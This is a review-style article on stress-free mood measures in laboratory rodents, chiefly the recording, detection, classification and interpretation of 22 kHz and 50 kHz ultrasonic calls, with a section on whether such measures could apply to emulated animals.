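# Ultrasonic calls, play, sleep and home-cage behavior as mood measures in real and emulated animals

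## What a mood measure without imposed stress must show

People who keep rats and mice for research often need to know what mood the animals are in. A veterinarian may want to know whether a type of cage makes them miserable, and a pharmacologist whether a compound might treat depression. The animals can't report how they feel, so both have to infer it from something they can record. Most established tests stress the animal first or train it for a long time. Four kinds of measure need neither: ultrasonic calls (above about 20 kHz, too high for people to hear), social play, sleep, and home-cage behavior that sensors record around the clock. The same measures might also work for an animal that exists only as a computer simulation of a nervous system, although its voice and movements would come from a simulated body.

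### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is a feeling state with a valence (whether it is good or bad) and a level of arousal (how activated the animal is). A rat in a play fight is in a good state with high arousal, while a rat that has just escaped a threat and settled down is in a good state with low arousal. Bad states also vary in arousal, and Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, place the arrival of a punishment at the high end and the loss of a reward at the low end.

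To assign valence, Mendl and Paul (2020), in *Animal affect and decision-making*, define a reward as anything an animal will work for and a punisher as anything it will work to escape or avoid. Rewards and the signs that predict them produce positive affect, and punishers and their signs produce negative affect. If a rat presses a lever for food, the food is a reward, and the amount of pressing the rat will do gives a rough idea of how good the resulting state is. This definition leaves open whether the rat consciously feels anything. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, writes that subjective experience is private, so researchers can only infer it, however carefully they check their indicators.

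An emotion is a brief affective state that an event sets off, such as the rat's response when the food drops into the tray. A mood lasts longer and isn't about any single event. *Mood As Cumulative Expectation Mismatch* (2017) says moods typically last days or weeks; Mason gives hours to weeks for people, and adds that a mood changes how readily someone has good or bad emotions. Pryce (2026) describes a plausible rodent example in *From Struggling (With) Screening Tests to Mouse Models of Depression‐Relevant Neurobehavioral States*. After 15 days of attacks by other males, male mice froze more than unstressed mice while learning that a tone predicted a mild shock. The tone and the shock had nothing to do with the attackers, so the attacks had changed how the mice responded to bad events in general.

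Emotions affect mood. Paul and Mendl picture mood as a background band and each emotion as a spike above or below it that shifts the band slightly in the same direction. In their account, mood then works like a prior expectation, so an animal that has recently met many rewards behaves as if more are coming.

### What the usual tests impose

The forced swim test and the tail suspension test are the two most widely used rodent screens for antidepressants, according to *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder* (2024). In the forced swim test, an experimenter puts a rat in a cylinder of water it can't escape, for 15 minutes the first day and 5 minutes the next. A mouse swims once, usually for 6 minutes. In the tail suspension test, the experimenter tapes the tip of a mouse's tail to a lever and leaves the mouse hanging for 6 minutes. Both tests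 score the time the animal spends motionless. Porsolt and colleagues, who introduced the rat test in 1977, interpreted immobility as a sign of despair, partly because antidepressants reduce it.

Pryce thinks this reading is a mistake, for good reasons. A single dose of a drug that blocks the reuptake of serotonin and related transmitters prolongs swimming immediately, while patients on the same drugs wait one to two weeks for relief. An animal that stops swimming may also have learned that swimming won't get it out of the cylinder. Gencturk and Unal (2024), in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, add that a few minutes of acute stress do not resemble how depression develops in people, over time and from several causes.

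Chronic stress procedures come closer to that history, but they harm the animal more. In the 15-day procedure, the experimenter puts a mouse into the cage of a different aggressive male each day, until it has been attacked for a total of 60 seconds or 10 minutes have passed. The mouse spends the rest of the day behind a perforated divider, where it can still see, hear and smell its attacker.

Judgement bias tests don't subject the animal to attacks. They measure whether it responds to an ambiguous cue as if the cue predicted something good or something bad, on the theory that mood influences the response. But the animal must first learn what the unambiguous cues mean, which can take long training. The handling and rewards involved in that training become part of the life the test is supposed to assess.

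There are scientific as well as ethical reasons to measure mood without imposing stress. Wolfensohn, Baumans and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research*, warn that stress can severely confound research results. Even a short visit to an unfamiliar arena can be stressful. Lewejohann, Stiedl and colleagues (2026), in *Home cage-based phenotyping in rodents*, point out that handling and novel surroundings trigger hormonal stress responses, and that a test of a few minutes covers only a small part of the animal's day. A test built around an emergency also reveals little about whether an animal is doing well. Standard health checks don't fill that gap. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, note that a normal body weight or a low level of stress hormones doesn't distinguish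 a good state from a neutral one. Behavior that animals show spontaneously, or because they find it rewarding, might make that distinction.

### Stress-free is not the same as non-invasive

"No imposed stressor" refers to what the experimenter does to the animal to get a reading, while "non-invasive" refers to what the equipment does to its body. The forced swim test is stressful but non-invasive, because it breaks no skin. Sleep recording with implanted electrodes is invasive, because it requires surgery on the animal's head beforehand, but nobody disturbs the animal during the recording and it sleeps when it likes.

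Surgery can alter the behavior a researcher wants to measure. In *Comparative Evaluation of Analgesics in a Murine Bile Duct Ligation Model* (2025), mice burrowed less, built nests less and had higher heart rates after surgeons implanted a transmitter. Lewejohann and colleagues describe work by Abdollahi Nejat and colleagues in which mice had still not fully regained their normal activity six days after brain surgery, although their body weight had changed little. A laboratory that used weight to judge recovery would start recording too early.

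A camera over the cage meets both conditions, but an animal that isn't stressed by the measurement can still be stressed by its housing. Mason cites evidence that conventional laboratory caging is a source of cumulative stress. Some equipment also works only with one animal per cage, and living alone profoundly changes rodent behavior, so even a sensor that never touches the animal can cause stress through the housing it requires.

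### Four questions for every measure

Mason's term for the general requirement is construct validity: a number has to reflect the state that it is supposed to reflect. She gives five ways to check an indicator of bad states:

- It accompanies the state in people who report having it.
- It appears when animals face things they avoid.
- It appears in conditions that would have threatened their ancestors' survival or reproduction.
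- Drugs that change affect also change it.
- It agrees with indicators that other researchers have already validated.

Each check rests on a different assumption, so passing several is stronger evidence than passing one. Someone choosing among measures can ask these questions of each. Does it separate good states from bad, and not only calm from aroused? Does it vary by degree? Does it reflect lasting mood or only the moment? What else changes it?

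Arousal is the easiest thing to mistake for valence. *Non-invasive physiological indicators of welfare in dairy cows* (2026) gives the example of cortisol, a stress hormone whose level in the blood rises during both pleasant and unpleasant excitement. Paul and Mendl conclude that the rate and pitch of calls track arousal across many mammals, while the vocal signs of valence differ from species to species. An experiment that compares frightened rats with resting rats therefore can't show whether its measure responds to valence or arousal. It needs a good event and a bad event that excite the animals about equally, and preferably a calm version of each.

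A graded measure rises or falls gradually with the state. Mason contrasts this with an indicator that jumps at a threshold, which can show when suffering has become severe but can't rank two mild states. Many rodent measures also reach a ceiling in good states. Burrowing declines in pain and after surgery, but Jirkof and colleagues point out that most strains already burrow a great deal under standard conditions, so nobody knows whether a mouse in a good mood would burrow more than one in a neutral mood.

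A brief measurement usually mixes mood with momentary emotion. Mason lists vocalizations, facial expressions and postures as potential indicators of emotions, and judgement biases, apathy and the tendency to startle as potential indicators of moods. By this division, a rat's call should be read as a sign of momentary emotion unless evidence shows otherwise. To measure mood, researchers can record for days, so that the effects of single events average out, or present the same event repeatedly and see whether the response shifts, since a mood should change how strongly the animal reacts. In both cases it helps to have a separate measure of mood, such as the affective bias test, in which a rat chooses between two equally rewarded cues that it learned in different states.

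The list of other things that change rodent behavior is long. Activity in the home cage is a good illustration, because all of the following examples from Lewejohann and colleagues concern mice that nobody was trying to make happy or unhappy:

- Females in oestrus, the fertile phase of their cycle, were up to 30% more active than males.
- In a colony that researchers followed for 18 months, activity fell between the ages of 5 and 14 months and then partly recovered. It also varied with the weekly cage cleaning.
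- Activity declined as lung tumors grew, and it was low in a model of diabetes.

Temperature and strain also affect behavior. A mouse may build an elaborate nest because it is cold, as Jirkof and colleagues observe, and a sick or solitary mouse may need more warmth than a healthy one in a group. Inbred strains differ in how much of almost every behavior they show.

Sometimes it is unclear which direction of change indicates a better mood. Play usually stops in unpleasant situations, but Jirkof and colleagues report that it can increase under certain kinds of stress, and in young mice after poor maternal care, so a researcher could explain any result after seeing it. Mason (2023), in *Animal welfare research is fascinating, ethical, and useful*, asks researchers to decide what a rise or a fall will mean before the study begins.

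### Emulated animals and the chain from state to signal

An emulated animal is a simulation of a particular kind of animal's nervous system, detailed enough to reproduce its activity and behavior. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg's recipe for making an emulation, which is to scan a brain's structure in detail and then build a software model so faithful that its internal causal structure is essentially the same as the original's. This internal structure distinguishes an emulation from an imitation. A programmer could easily write a cartoon rat that plays recorded calls whenever a user strokes it, but those calls would carry no information about its mood, because nothing in the program corresponds to a mood.

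Nobody knows whether an emulation could feel anything. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed a principle of analogy. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, it holds that people should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and give it the care they would owe the living animal. On this view, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, people should not pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail either. Sandberg told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the pain systems. The principle of analogy has a precedent in work with living animals, where people already consider pain in light of an "analogy postulate" and the precautionary principle, according to *Recognition of pain and distress* (2026).

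Sandberg's principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty. It isn't evidence that an emulated mouse suffers, and he expects no easy proof either way. Chomanski reports an objection by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the brain's specific hardware, such as the way neurons convert information back and forth between electrical and chemical form. If so, an emulated rat could make every call of an unhappy rat without being unhappy, and no behavioral measure would reveal the difference. Such a measure might still show whether the emulation is in the functional state that accompanies feeling bad in a living rat. Someone who accepts the principle of analogy needs to know this to apply it.

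Whether a measure can show this depends on how the reading is produced. In a living animal, an internal state influences a motor command, the command drives the body, and the body produces a signal that a device records. When a rat calls, the command passes through the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that gates vocalization. The breath and larynx then turn the command into sound, which a microphone records.

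Each step between an animal's mood and its score can fail or introduce something unrelated to mood. Paul and Mendl raise the possibility that evolution shaped some expressions as signals to other animals, in which case the command to produce them may not match what the sender feels. A physical problem can also change the measure without a change in mood. Lewejohann and colleagues describe mice with a model of myotonic dystrophy, an inherited disease of nerve and muscle, that rest far more than normal at night, when mice are usually active. The researchers compare this to the daytime sleepiness of human patients, but weak muscles could also lower a movement count. Finally, the beliefs of the person scoring the signal can affect the score. Mason's 2023 commentary describes an experiment by Tuyttens and colleagues in which students scored cattle on video as panting more when they believed that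 the animals were hot.

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* (2013) remarks that an emulated brain needs an emulated body and surroundings to function properly. Somebody has to write that body, including the body controller, the software that turns the output of simulated neurons into movement or sound. The controller can lose a difference that was present in the neurons, or add lifelike detail that wasn't. Calls, play and home-cage movement all pass through it. The electrical signs of sleep come directly from the brain, so they depend on the controller much less.

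## Recording, detecting and sorting ultrasonic calls

To measure a rat's calls, a researcher records sound too high for people to hear, converts it into a spectrogram, finds the calls, discards the noise and sorts what remains. Every step involves choices, so two laboratories can get different counts from the same rat.

### Microphone and sampling rate

Ordinary microphones respond poorly above 20 kHz, so researchers use condenser microphones built for ultrasound or devices sold for recording bats. In *Refinement of tickling protocols to improve positive animal welfare in laboratory rats*, Bombail, Brown and colleagues (2025) pointed a bat microphone at the arena floor from 40 cm away. In *Ultrasonic vocalisations in the Flinders Sensitive Line rat*, Kai, Parada Iglesias and colleagues (2025) also tickled rats, but fixed their microphone 20 cm above the cage floor. The distance has to be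 the same for every group, because doubling it in open air makes a sound about 6 decibels quieter, which can be enough to lose a faint call in the background noise.

Too much amplification can also distort a recording. According to Noldus, a company that makes recording systems for animal research, it cuts off the peaks of loud sounds and adds frequencies the animal never produced. These lie at multiples of the true frequency, so an overloaded 22 kHz call can leave traces near 44 and 66 kHz, in the range of 50 kHz calls.

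Recording the room without animals is also worthwhile, because electrical equipment can emit ultrasound. Bigelow, Pope and Sohasky (2026), in *Presence of ultrasonic noise in the housing colony affects behavior and physiology*, found that such noise can affect the rats as well as the recording.

A digital recorder measures sound pressure at regular intervals and needs more than two measurements, or samples, per cycle to capture a frequency. Recording an 80 kHz call therefore requires more than 160,000 samples a second. At a lower rate, the call may appear at the wrong frequency. For example, an 80 kHz tone sampled 150,000 times a second appears at 70 kHz unless a filter removes it first. Many laboratories use 250,000 samples a second, which captures frequencies up to 125 kHz. At that rate and two bytes a sample, one microphone produces about 43 GB of data a day, and six cages with one microphone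 each produce 1.8 TB a week.

Short recording sessions keep the files manageable. Popik, Cyrano and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning algorithms reveal increased social activity in rats*, kept six pairs of rats in recording boxes for six days but recorded sound for only 40 minutes a day, around the times when the lights went on and off. At two bytes a sample, these recordings take up 1.2 GB per box per day.

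### From sound to picture

Software cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices and measures how loud each slice is at each frequency. It plots the results as a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brightness shows loudness.

Longer slices of audio separate pitches more finely but blur events in time. Anis, Kellis and colleagues (2025), in *A Reliable and Efficient Detection Pipeline for Rodent Ultrasonic Vocalizations*, used 10 ms slices, which can distinguish pitches 100 Hz apart. Kai and colleagues used slices of about a third of a millisecond, which can distinguish pitches only if they are at least about 3 kHz apart. The 10 ms slices suit 22 kHz calls, which last hundreds of milliseconds and barely change pitch, but they would blur a trill that rises and falls three times in 30 ms.

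### Finding the calls

To score calls by hand, a person scrolls through the spectrogram and marks each one. Scoring five minutes of recording can take up to two hours. Even experienced scorers disagree, more often about a call's type than about whether there was a call.

Detection software marks calls automatically. ContourUSV, written by Anis and colleagues, needs no training examples. It smooths the spectrogram, sets a brightness threshold to suit the image, joins bright fragments that nearly touch, and draws a box around each remaining shape. The edges of the box give the call's start, end, lowest pitch and highest pitch. DeepSqueak uses a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognize calls.

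Anis and colleagues compared four programs with manual scoring, using recordings of rats undergoing fear conditioning and rat recordings published with another program, USVSEG. Precision is the share of software-marked time in which a rat was actually calling. Recall is the share of actual calling time that the software marked.

| Program | Precision / recall, fear conditioning | Precision / recall, USVSEG rats | Run time, fear-conditioning dataset |
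|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSqueak | 0.23 / 0.97 | 0.24 / 1.00 | 43 minutes |
| JTM | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.24 | over 22 hours |
| USVSEG | 0.42 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.90 | over 5 hours |
| ContourUSV | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 6 minutes |

USVSEG and ContourUSV each had the best balance of precision and recall on recordings supplied by its own developers, which is a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure from someone else's laboratory.

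DeepSqueak missed very few calls but made far too many false detections, which matters less if people review its output. In *A Subtype of Ultrasonic Vocalizations during Palatable Food Consumption in Rats*, Murata, Ikedo and colleagues (2026) had trained raters inspect every detection and remove the false ones. They also searched 30 sessions for trills by eye, and DeepSqueak had detected 439 of the 443. DeepSqueak has separate networks for short and long calls, and in *Marked sex differences are observed in heroin acquisition and affective states* (2025), researchers ran both and then checked the results by hand.

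Newer programs still need checking. The 2026 detector *USV-DETR* reaches an average precision of 94.5%, according to its Hugging Face page, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. But its training recordings all came from mouse pups 5 to 15 days old, and nobody has validated it on other species or recording setups. For *Brain-immune interactions generate pathogen-specific sickness states* (2025), researchers trained a different network on almost 41,000 labelled calls, but it still detected faint calls inconsistently, so they added those by hand.

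A laboratory can retrain a detector on its own recordings or first try it on other people's. *Can you squeak up, please?* (Cahill, Ey and Torquet, 2026) describes mouseTube 2.0, an open database that now accepts rat recordings as well as mouse ones.

### How far to trust an automatic count

Bombail and colleagues checked DeepSqueak on their own data. Experienced staff counted the calls in 64 of the 728 recordings, and the software's counts differed from theirs by −3.8 calls on average, with a spread of 15.8. The researchers saw no systematic bias. If 15.8 is the standard deviation, as the notation suggests, the average difference has a standard error of 15.8/√64, or about 2 calls, so a systematic error of between zero and 8 calls would fit the data.

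This is accurate enough to compare groups. Averaging one session from each of 16 rats reduces the random error to 15.8/√16, or about 4 calls, and subtracting one group's average from another's cancels any constant bias. Tickled rats in this study made at least 33 more calls per 30-second session than controls, so counting errors of this size could hardly have produced the difference.

The bias cancels only if it is the same in both groups. A tickling hand rustles the bedding, while the hand in the control sessions stayed still, so the software could easily make more mistakes in one condition. Anyone repeating the check should count enough recordings from each condition to measure the software's errors in each separately.

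For a single animal, the check is much less reassuring. On the same assumption, the two counts of one recording would differ by anything from −35 to +27 calls in about 95% of cases, so a rat that scores 60 calls on Monday and 40 on Tuesday may not have changed. Averaging six sessions would cut the standard deviation to about 6 calls, provided that the errors are independent, which they won't be if the rat calls quietly and the software misses its calls every day.

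### Rejecting noise

Rodents make a lot of non-vocal noise. Abbasi, Balazs and colleagues (2026), in *Training Set Synthesis for Bioacoustic Denoising*, point out that mice do this mostly while moving and interacting, which is also when they call most. This is a serious problem for a mood measure, because if a detector mistakes some footsteps for calls, a more active animal will seem to call more, whatever its mood.

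A filter can remove noise below the frequency of the calls. Abbasi and colleagues say a typical filter for mice keeps 40 to 120 kHz, but this would remove every 22 kHz call from a rat recording. Noise at the same frequency as the calls is harder to remove. One approach uses tonality, the degree to which a sound's energy is concentrated at one frequency. *Neuronal, affective, and sensory correlates of targeted helping behavior* (2024) rejected sounds with a tonality below 0.35, because calls are nearly pure tones, unlike the sound of scratching in the bedding.

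Abbasi and colleagues trained a neural network to remove noise from recordings of mouse calls. Clean recordings are rare, so they traced the pitch of real calls, rebuilt clean versions from the traces, and added noise. The network learned to recover the clean versions from the noisy ones. A program that sorts calls into types did better after training on the cleaned audio, including on recordings of wild and laboratory mice it had not been trained on. The method should suit other tonal calls, but they tested it only on mice.

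### The limits of 22 kHz and 50 kHz calls

The two main classes of adult rat calls differ in both pitch and length. Takahashi, Kashino and Hironaka (2010), in *Structure of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Its Relevance to Behavior*, used an algorithm to group calls without setting the number of groups in advance. It found one group averaging 25 kHz and 629 ms, and two others averaging 42 kHz and 31 ms, and 59 kHz and 9 ms. The gap between the first group and the other two is wide, and researchers set the cutoff within it by convention. Wöhr and Schwarting, in *Ultrasonic vocalizations as a tool for research on emotion and motivation*, give limits from the older literature, and *TrackUSF, a novel tool for automated ultrasonic vocalization analysis* gives a different set.

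| Source | 22 kHz call | 50 kHz call |
|---|---|---|
| Wöhr and Schwarting | 18–32 kHz, 300–4,000 ms | 32–96 kHz, 30–50 ms |
| Bombail and colleagues | 20–30 kHz, 500–3,000 ms | 30–80 kHz, 10–400 ms |
| *TrackUSF* | 20–30 kHz, 150–3,000 ms | 40–80 kHz, 10–150 ms |

A 200 ms call at 25 kHz counts as a 22 kHz call under the *TrackUSF* limits but is too short under the other two sets. A 40 ms call at 35 kHz counts as a 50 kHz call under every set except *TrackUSF*'s.

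Pitch alone is a poor criterion for sorting calls. *Adult rat ultrasonic vocalizations and reward* (2024) reported 1,227 calls in the 22 kHz band from rats given cocaine, amphetamine or saline. All but five lasted less than 100 ms, so a 300 ms minimum would have removed nearly all of them. Kai and colleagues had a similar problem with young rats. Of 74 rats, 40 gave calls below 30 kHz that were too short or too variable in pitch to be 22 kHz calls. The researchers left these calls out, and by day 13 only three rats still gave them. Long calls near 44 kHz fit neither standard class, since they are close in pitch to 50 kHz calls but as long as 22 kHz calls.

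The rule for where one call ends also affects the count. Kai and colleagues required 20 ms of silence between calls and treated any sound shorter than 5 ms as noise. Takahashi and colleagues split calls at jumps in pitch and counted the pieces. A call with one jump in pitch counts as one call under the first rule and two under the second.

### Fourteen types, and calls that fit none

Wright and colleagues (2010) divided 50 kHz calls into 14 types by their shape on the spectrogram. Flat calls hold their pitch, and short calls are too brief to show much shape. Ramps rise or fall in pitch, and inverted-U calls rise and then fall. Step-up, step-down, multi-step and split calls jump between pitches. Trills oscillate rapidly in pitch. The remaining types are complex calls or combinations, such as a flat call joined to a trill.

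Sorting calls is slow, and many are hard to classify. Kai and colleagues counted more than 71,000 calls but sorted only about 2,100, from the first 15-second bouts of stimulation on a single day. Of these, 26% fitted no type and went into a miscellaneous group. Each type's percentage depends on whether the total includes that group. If 20 calls in 100 are trills and 26 are miscellaneous, trills make up 20% of all calls but 27% of those assigned a type, so a report needs to state which total it used.

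Bombail and colleagues planned to sort calls by Wright's types but ran out of time, so they used two measurements from DeepSqueak instead: the range of pitch within a call and how far its contour departs from a straight line. Other researchers merge the types. *The McGill Transgenic Rat Model of Alzheimer's Disease* uses a few broad groups to avoid ambiguous cases, and *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization* notes that many studies distinguish only flat from frequency-modulated calls.

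Researchers also keep finding new types. Murata and colleagues trained a statistical model on 11 measurements of 7,909 calls to distinguish calls rats made before receiving chocolate from those they made afterwards. The model helped them identify an inverted-U call at about 40 kHz that rats made while eating the chocolate. A scorer using only Wright's types would have grouped it with the other inverted-U calls. For most purposes, the split into flat and frequency-modulated calls is safer because scorers can apply it consistently to every call.

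### Count, rate or share

A raw count of calls is fine if all sessions have the same length. Otherwise researchers divide the count by session length, as Bombail and colleagues did to correct for small differences between sessions.

The share of calls that are frequency-modulated can rank rats differently from the number of modulated calls. If one rat gives 100 calls, 30 of them modulated, and another gives 20 calls, 10 of them modulated, the second has the higher share (50% against 30%), but the first gave three times as many modulated calls. Shares are also unstable when there are few calls. Kai and colleagues sorted 2,074 calls from tickled rats but only 57 from lightly touched rats, so a handful of trills would visibly change the second group's profile. Reporting modulated calls per minute along with the total call rate avoids both problems and lets readers calculate the share.

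Calls from the same rat are not independent observations. In the cocaine study, one of the 12 rats made more than 60% of all calls in the 22 kHz band, so pooling calls across animals would have made that rat's behavior look like a group result.

### Which animal called

Rats and mice call most in company, and a recording from a single microphone doesn't show which animal called. Sterling, Teunisse and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rodent ultrasonic vocal interaction resolved with millimeter precision using hybrid beamforming* that mouse calls are hard to assign to individuals because mice move freely, show no visible sign of calling, and mostly call at close range. In the pairs they recorded, the animals' snouts were within 10 cm of each other for about 93% of calls.

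Older solutions interfere with the animals, so they don't suit measuring mood in animals that interact freely. *Beyond the three-chamber test* lists cutting a nerve to one animal's larynx, anesthetizing that animal, and putting a wall between the two animals.

Using several microphones can make it easier to tell which animal called, because a call reaches the nearest microphone first and loudest. In the 2024 study of helping behavior, researchers used two microphones to assign calls to one of two rats on opposite sides of a box. Sterling and colleagues combined 64 small microphones with four high-quality ones, and assigned 91% of calls with a median error of 4.8 mm, about half the width of a mouse's snout. The remaining 9% tend to be very quiet calls or calls given when the snouts are almost touching, so they are not a random sample.

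That array hung over an open platform. *Acoustic camera system for measuring ultrasound communication in mice* describes a simpler one that works in a home cage. With paper towels between the plastic wall and an inner mesh cage to reduce echoes, its median error in locating calls was 15.8 mm. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ARBUR, a machine learning-based analysis system*, located the calls of freely moving rats in three dimensions. Jarvis, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mountable miniature microphones to identify and assign mouse ultrasonic vocalizations*, instead put a microphone on each mouse, which is cheaper, but the animal has to carry it.

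A laboratory without such equipment can still analyze the pair or the cage as a unit, but it loses the individual scores and needs more cages to reach the same statistical power.

### Calling in undisturbed pairs

Takahashi and colleagues recorded three pairs of male rats in ordinary housing, for two hours each during the dark period. They counted 1,785 calls, about five a minute per pair, though splitting calls into pieces raised the count. The rats made no calls while both were still. Of the 326 calls in the 25 kHz group, 319 came during fights. So did 37% of the higher-pitched calls, but the study counted grooming the other rat as fighting. It also didn't fully separate the callers, so these figures mix attackers' and defenders' calls.

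Most experiments record far more than five calls a minute. The pairs that Murata and colleagues recorded gave about 20 a minute before that day's chocolate, but they had eaten chocolate on earlier days and had just been moved to a soundproof box. In Edinburgh, single rats in the control group averaged 79 a minute with only a motionless hand in the arena. A "baseline" recorded in a test arena therefore already reflects the rats' response to the test.

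Baselines also shift with the time of day and with how long the animals have lived together. When the lights went off, the pairs of rats that Popik and colleagues observed fought more and made more 22 kHz calls and more flat and short 50 kHz calls, but not more frequency-modulated ones. The rats were strangers at the start, and over the six days they called less as they got used to their housing, but they did not fight less.

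## What 22 kHz and 50 kHz calls say about a rat's state

Researchers usually take 22 kHz calls as a sign that a rat is in a bad state and 50 kHz calls as a sign that it is in a good one. The evidence supports this fairly well for long 22 kHz calls made under threat and for trills, a type of 50 kHz call. It is much weaker for 50 kHz calls as a whole, because rats also make them when fighting, when running, and when a cage mate has just left.

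### When rats give each call

Rats give 22 kHz calls when they meet a cat, receive a foot shock, lose a fight to a dominant rat, or are handled by an unfamiliar person. They give 50 kHz calls when they play, mate, are tickled, or wait for an addictive drug. Both lists come from *Specific 50-kHz vocalizations are tightly linked to particular types of behavior* (Burke, Kisko and colleagues, 2017). Rats generally work to avoid what evokes 22 kHz calls and to obtain what evokes 50 kHz calls, so the two calls fit Mendl and Paul's definition of negative and positive affect.

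Arousal alone can't explain when rats make 50 kHz calls. Predator odors and cues that predict shock reduce 50 kHz calling, as Wöhr and Schwarting (2007) note in *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats*. A frightened rat is highly aroused, so it should make more 50 kHz calls if they reflected only arousal.

Better evidence comes from comparing different moments of the same encounter. In *Ultrasonic vocalizations of rats (Rattus norvegicus) during mating, play, and aggression* (2008), Burgdorf and colleagues found that trills and step calls, which are frequency-modulated 50 kHz calls, were associated with approach and other appetitive behavior during mating, play and aggression, and with how rewarding the encounter was. Flat 50 kHz calls were unrelated to either, and 22 kHz calls were associated with withdrawal. Most of the information about good states is therefore in the frequency-modulated calls,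 and including flat calls in the count makes it a weaker measure of those states.

### Dopamine and acetylcholine

*Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation* (Brudzynski, 2021) attributes the two calls to two systems that rise from the brainstem. One releases acetylcholine and produces anxiety along with 22 kHz calls. The other releases dopamine and produces a pleasant, appetitive state along with 50 kHz calls. Brudzynski regards the two states as mutually exclusive.

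Drug and brain stimulation experiments fit this scheme. Injecting carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, into certain parts of a rat's brain evokes long 22 kHz calls even when no threat is present. Anti-anxiety drugs reduce 22 kHz calls. Amphetamine and cocaine, which increase dopamine signaling, evoke many 50 kHz calls. Electrical stimulation of the brain's reward pathways, which rats will work to receive, does the same.

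The type of 50 kHz call is often more informative than the number of calls. Sundarakrishnan and Clarke (2022) summarize the drug studies in *Stable long-term individual differences in 50-kHz vocalization rate and call subtype prevalence*. Trills predominate when rats receive amphetamine, cocaine or repeated morphine, and an unpleasant dose of naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, suppresses trills. Flat calls make up a larger share during morphine withdrawal and after drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor. The total rate of 50 kHz calls didn't change in the withdrawal experiment, so counting calls alone would have missed the effect.

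However, dopamine is an imperfect marker of pleasure because it also helps drive movement and the pursuit of rewards, and amphetamine makes rats run around. Burke and colleagues answer part of this objection by noting that rats on amphetamine or cocaine call a lot whether or not they are moving. Many 50 kHz calls may still reflect eagerness for a reward more than enjoyment of it.

### Playing calls to other rats

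In a playback experiment, the experimenter plays recorded calls through a loudspeaker and observes how a listener responds. Wöhr and Schwarting tested male rats one at a time on a raised eight-arm maze with an ultrasonic loudspeaker beyond the end of one arm. After 15 quiet minutes, each rat heard one-minute recordings with ten-minute breaks between them. The 50 kHz recording contained 221 calls, most of them frequency-modulated, from a rat exploring a cage that smelled of its cage mate. The 22 kHz recording contained 29 calls from a rat that had received foot shocks.

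Twelve juvenile rats moved more during the 50 kHz calls and spent more time on the three arms nearest the loudspeaker, although they had preferred the far arms beforehand. They did not approach the loudspeaker during the 22 kHz calls. They moved less during those calls than during the 50 kHz calls, but no less than during background noise, so the 22 kHz calls inhibited movement weakly at best. Another 19 juveniles and 36 adults also approached 50 kHz calls.

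Rats also approached artificial tones that had the timing and average pitch of real 50 kHz calls but not their modulation, and adults approached these tones as readily as the calls. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Burgdorf and colleagues, in which rats worked to hear trills, avoided 22 kHz calls, and were indifferent to flat calls and tape hiss. Pitch may explain the difference, because Wöhr and Schwarting's tones had the average pitch of frequency-modulated calls, which differs from that of natural flat calls. The experiment by Burgdorf and colleagues is the stronger evidence about valence, because a rat may approach a strange sound out of curiosity but is less likely to keep working for a sound it doesn't find rewarding.

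In *Ultrasonic vocalizations as indicators of welfare for laboratory rats* (2007), Burman and colleagues tested whether hearing calls makes rats anxious. They used an emergence test, which measures how readily a rat enters an open arena. Twenty rats were less likely to emerge, took longer to do so and spent less time in the open when they heard 22 kHz calls than when they heard background noise. In a second experiment, 50 kHz calls made no difference to the same rats. These calls may not relieve anxiety, or the rats may have known the arena by then and had little anxiety left to relieve. Burman and colleagues conclude that 22 kHz calls could indicate the welfare of a whole group, including rats that only hear them.

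Rats' heart rates also respond differently to the two calls. Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues (2020), in *Playback of Alarm and Appetitive Calls*, gave 61 rats implanted transmitters and played each of them four ten-second sounds: natural calls of both types and artificial imitations. Heart rate rose after the 50 kHz sounds and fell during the 22 kHz sounds, and the difference lasted almost three minutes. The rats also moved more during the 50 kHz sounds and less after the 22 kHz sounds, which could explain some of the difference but not all of it, because heart rate dropped before the rats slowed down. A falling heart rate isn't specific to bad states, though. The 50 kHz sounds also caused a brief drop when they began, probably because the rats were attending to a new sound.

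The startle reflex is a better test of valence, because rats startle more at a sudden noise when they are afraid and less when they expect something pleasant. In *Positive emotional contagion by laughter-like 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, Bartsoen, Vloeberghs and colleagues (2026) measured startle while playing calls to 24 rats, half of them female, first as juveniles and again as young adults. They then repeated the experiment with a modified procedure and 32 other rats. In both experiments, 50 kHz calls reduced startle in both sexes and at both ages. The 22 kHz calls didn't increase it, although they have in other experiments.

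The timing of the 50 kHz calls could also explain the weaker startle. Any sound that comes shortly before a loud noise can weaken the startle, whether or not the sound is pleasant, and 50 kHz calls follow one another quickly. The experiments controlled for background noise but didn't include meaningless tones with the same timing as the calls. Still, the listeners' own calls support Bartsoen and colleagues' interpretation. Startle fell more in the 18 juveniles that gave more than four 50 kHz calls during the 50 kHz playback than in the six that gave fewer. This links a rat's calling to a separate measure of its own state, as does the correlation between calls during tickling and results in the affective bias test.

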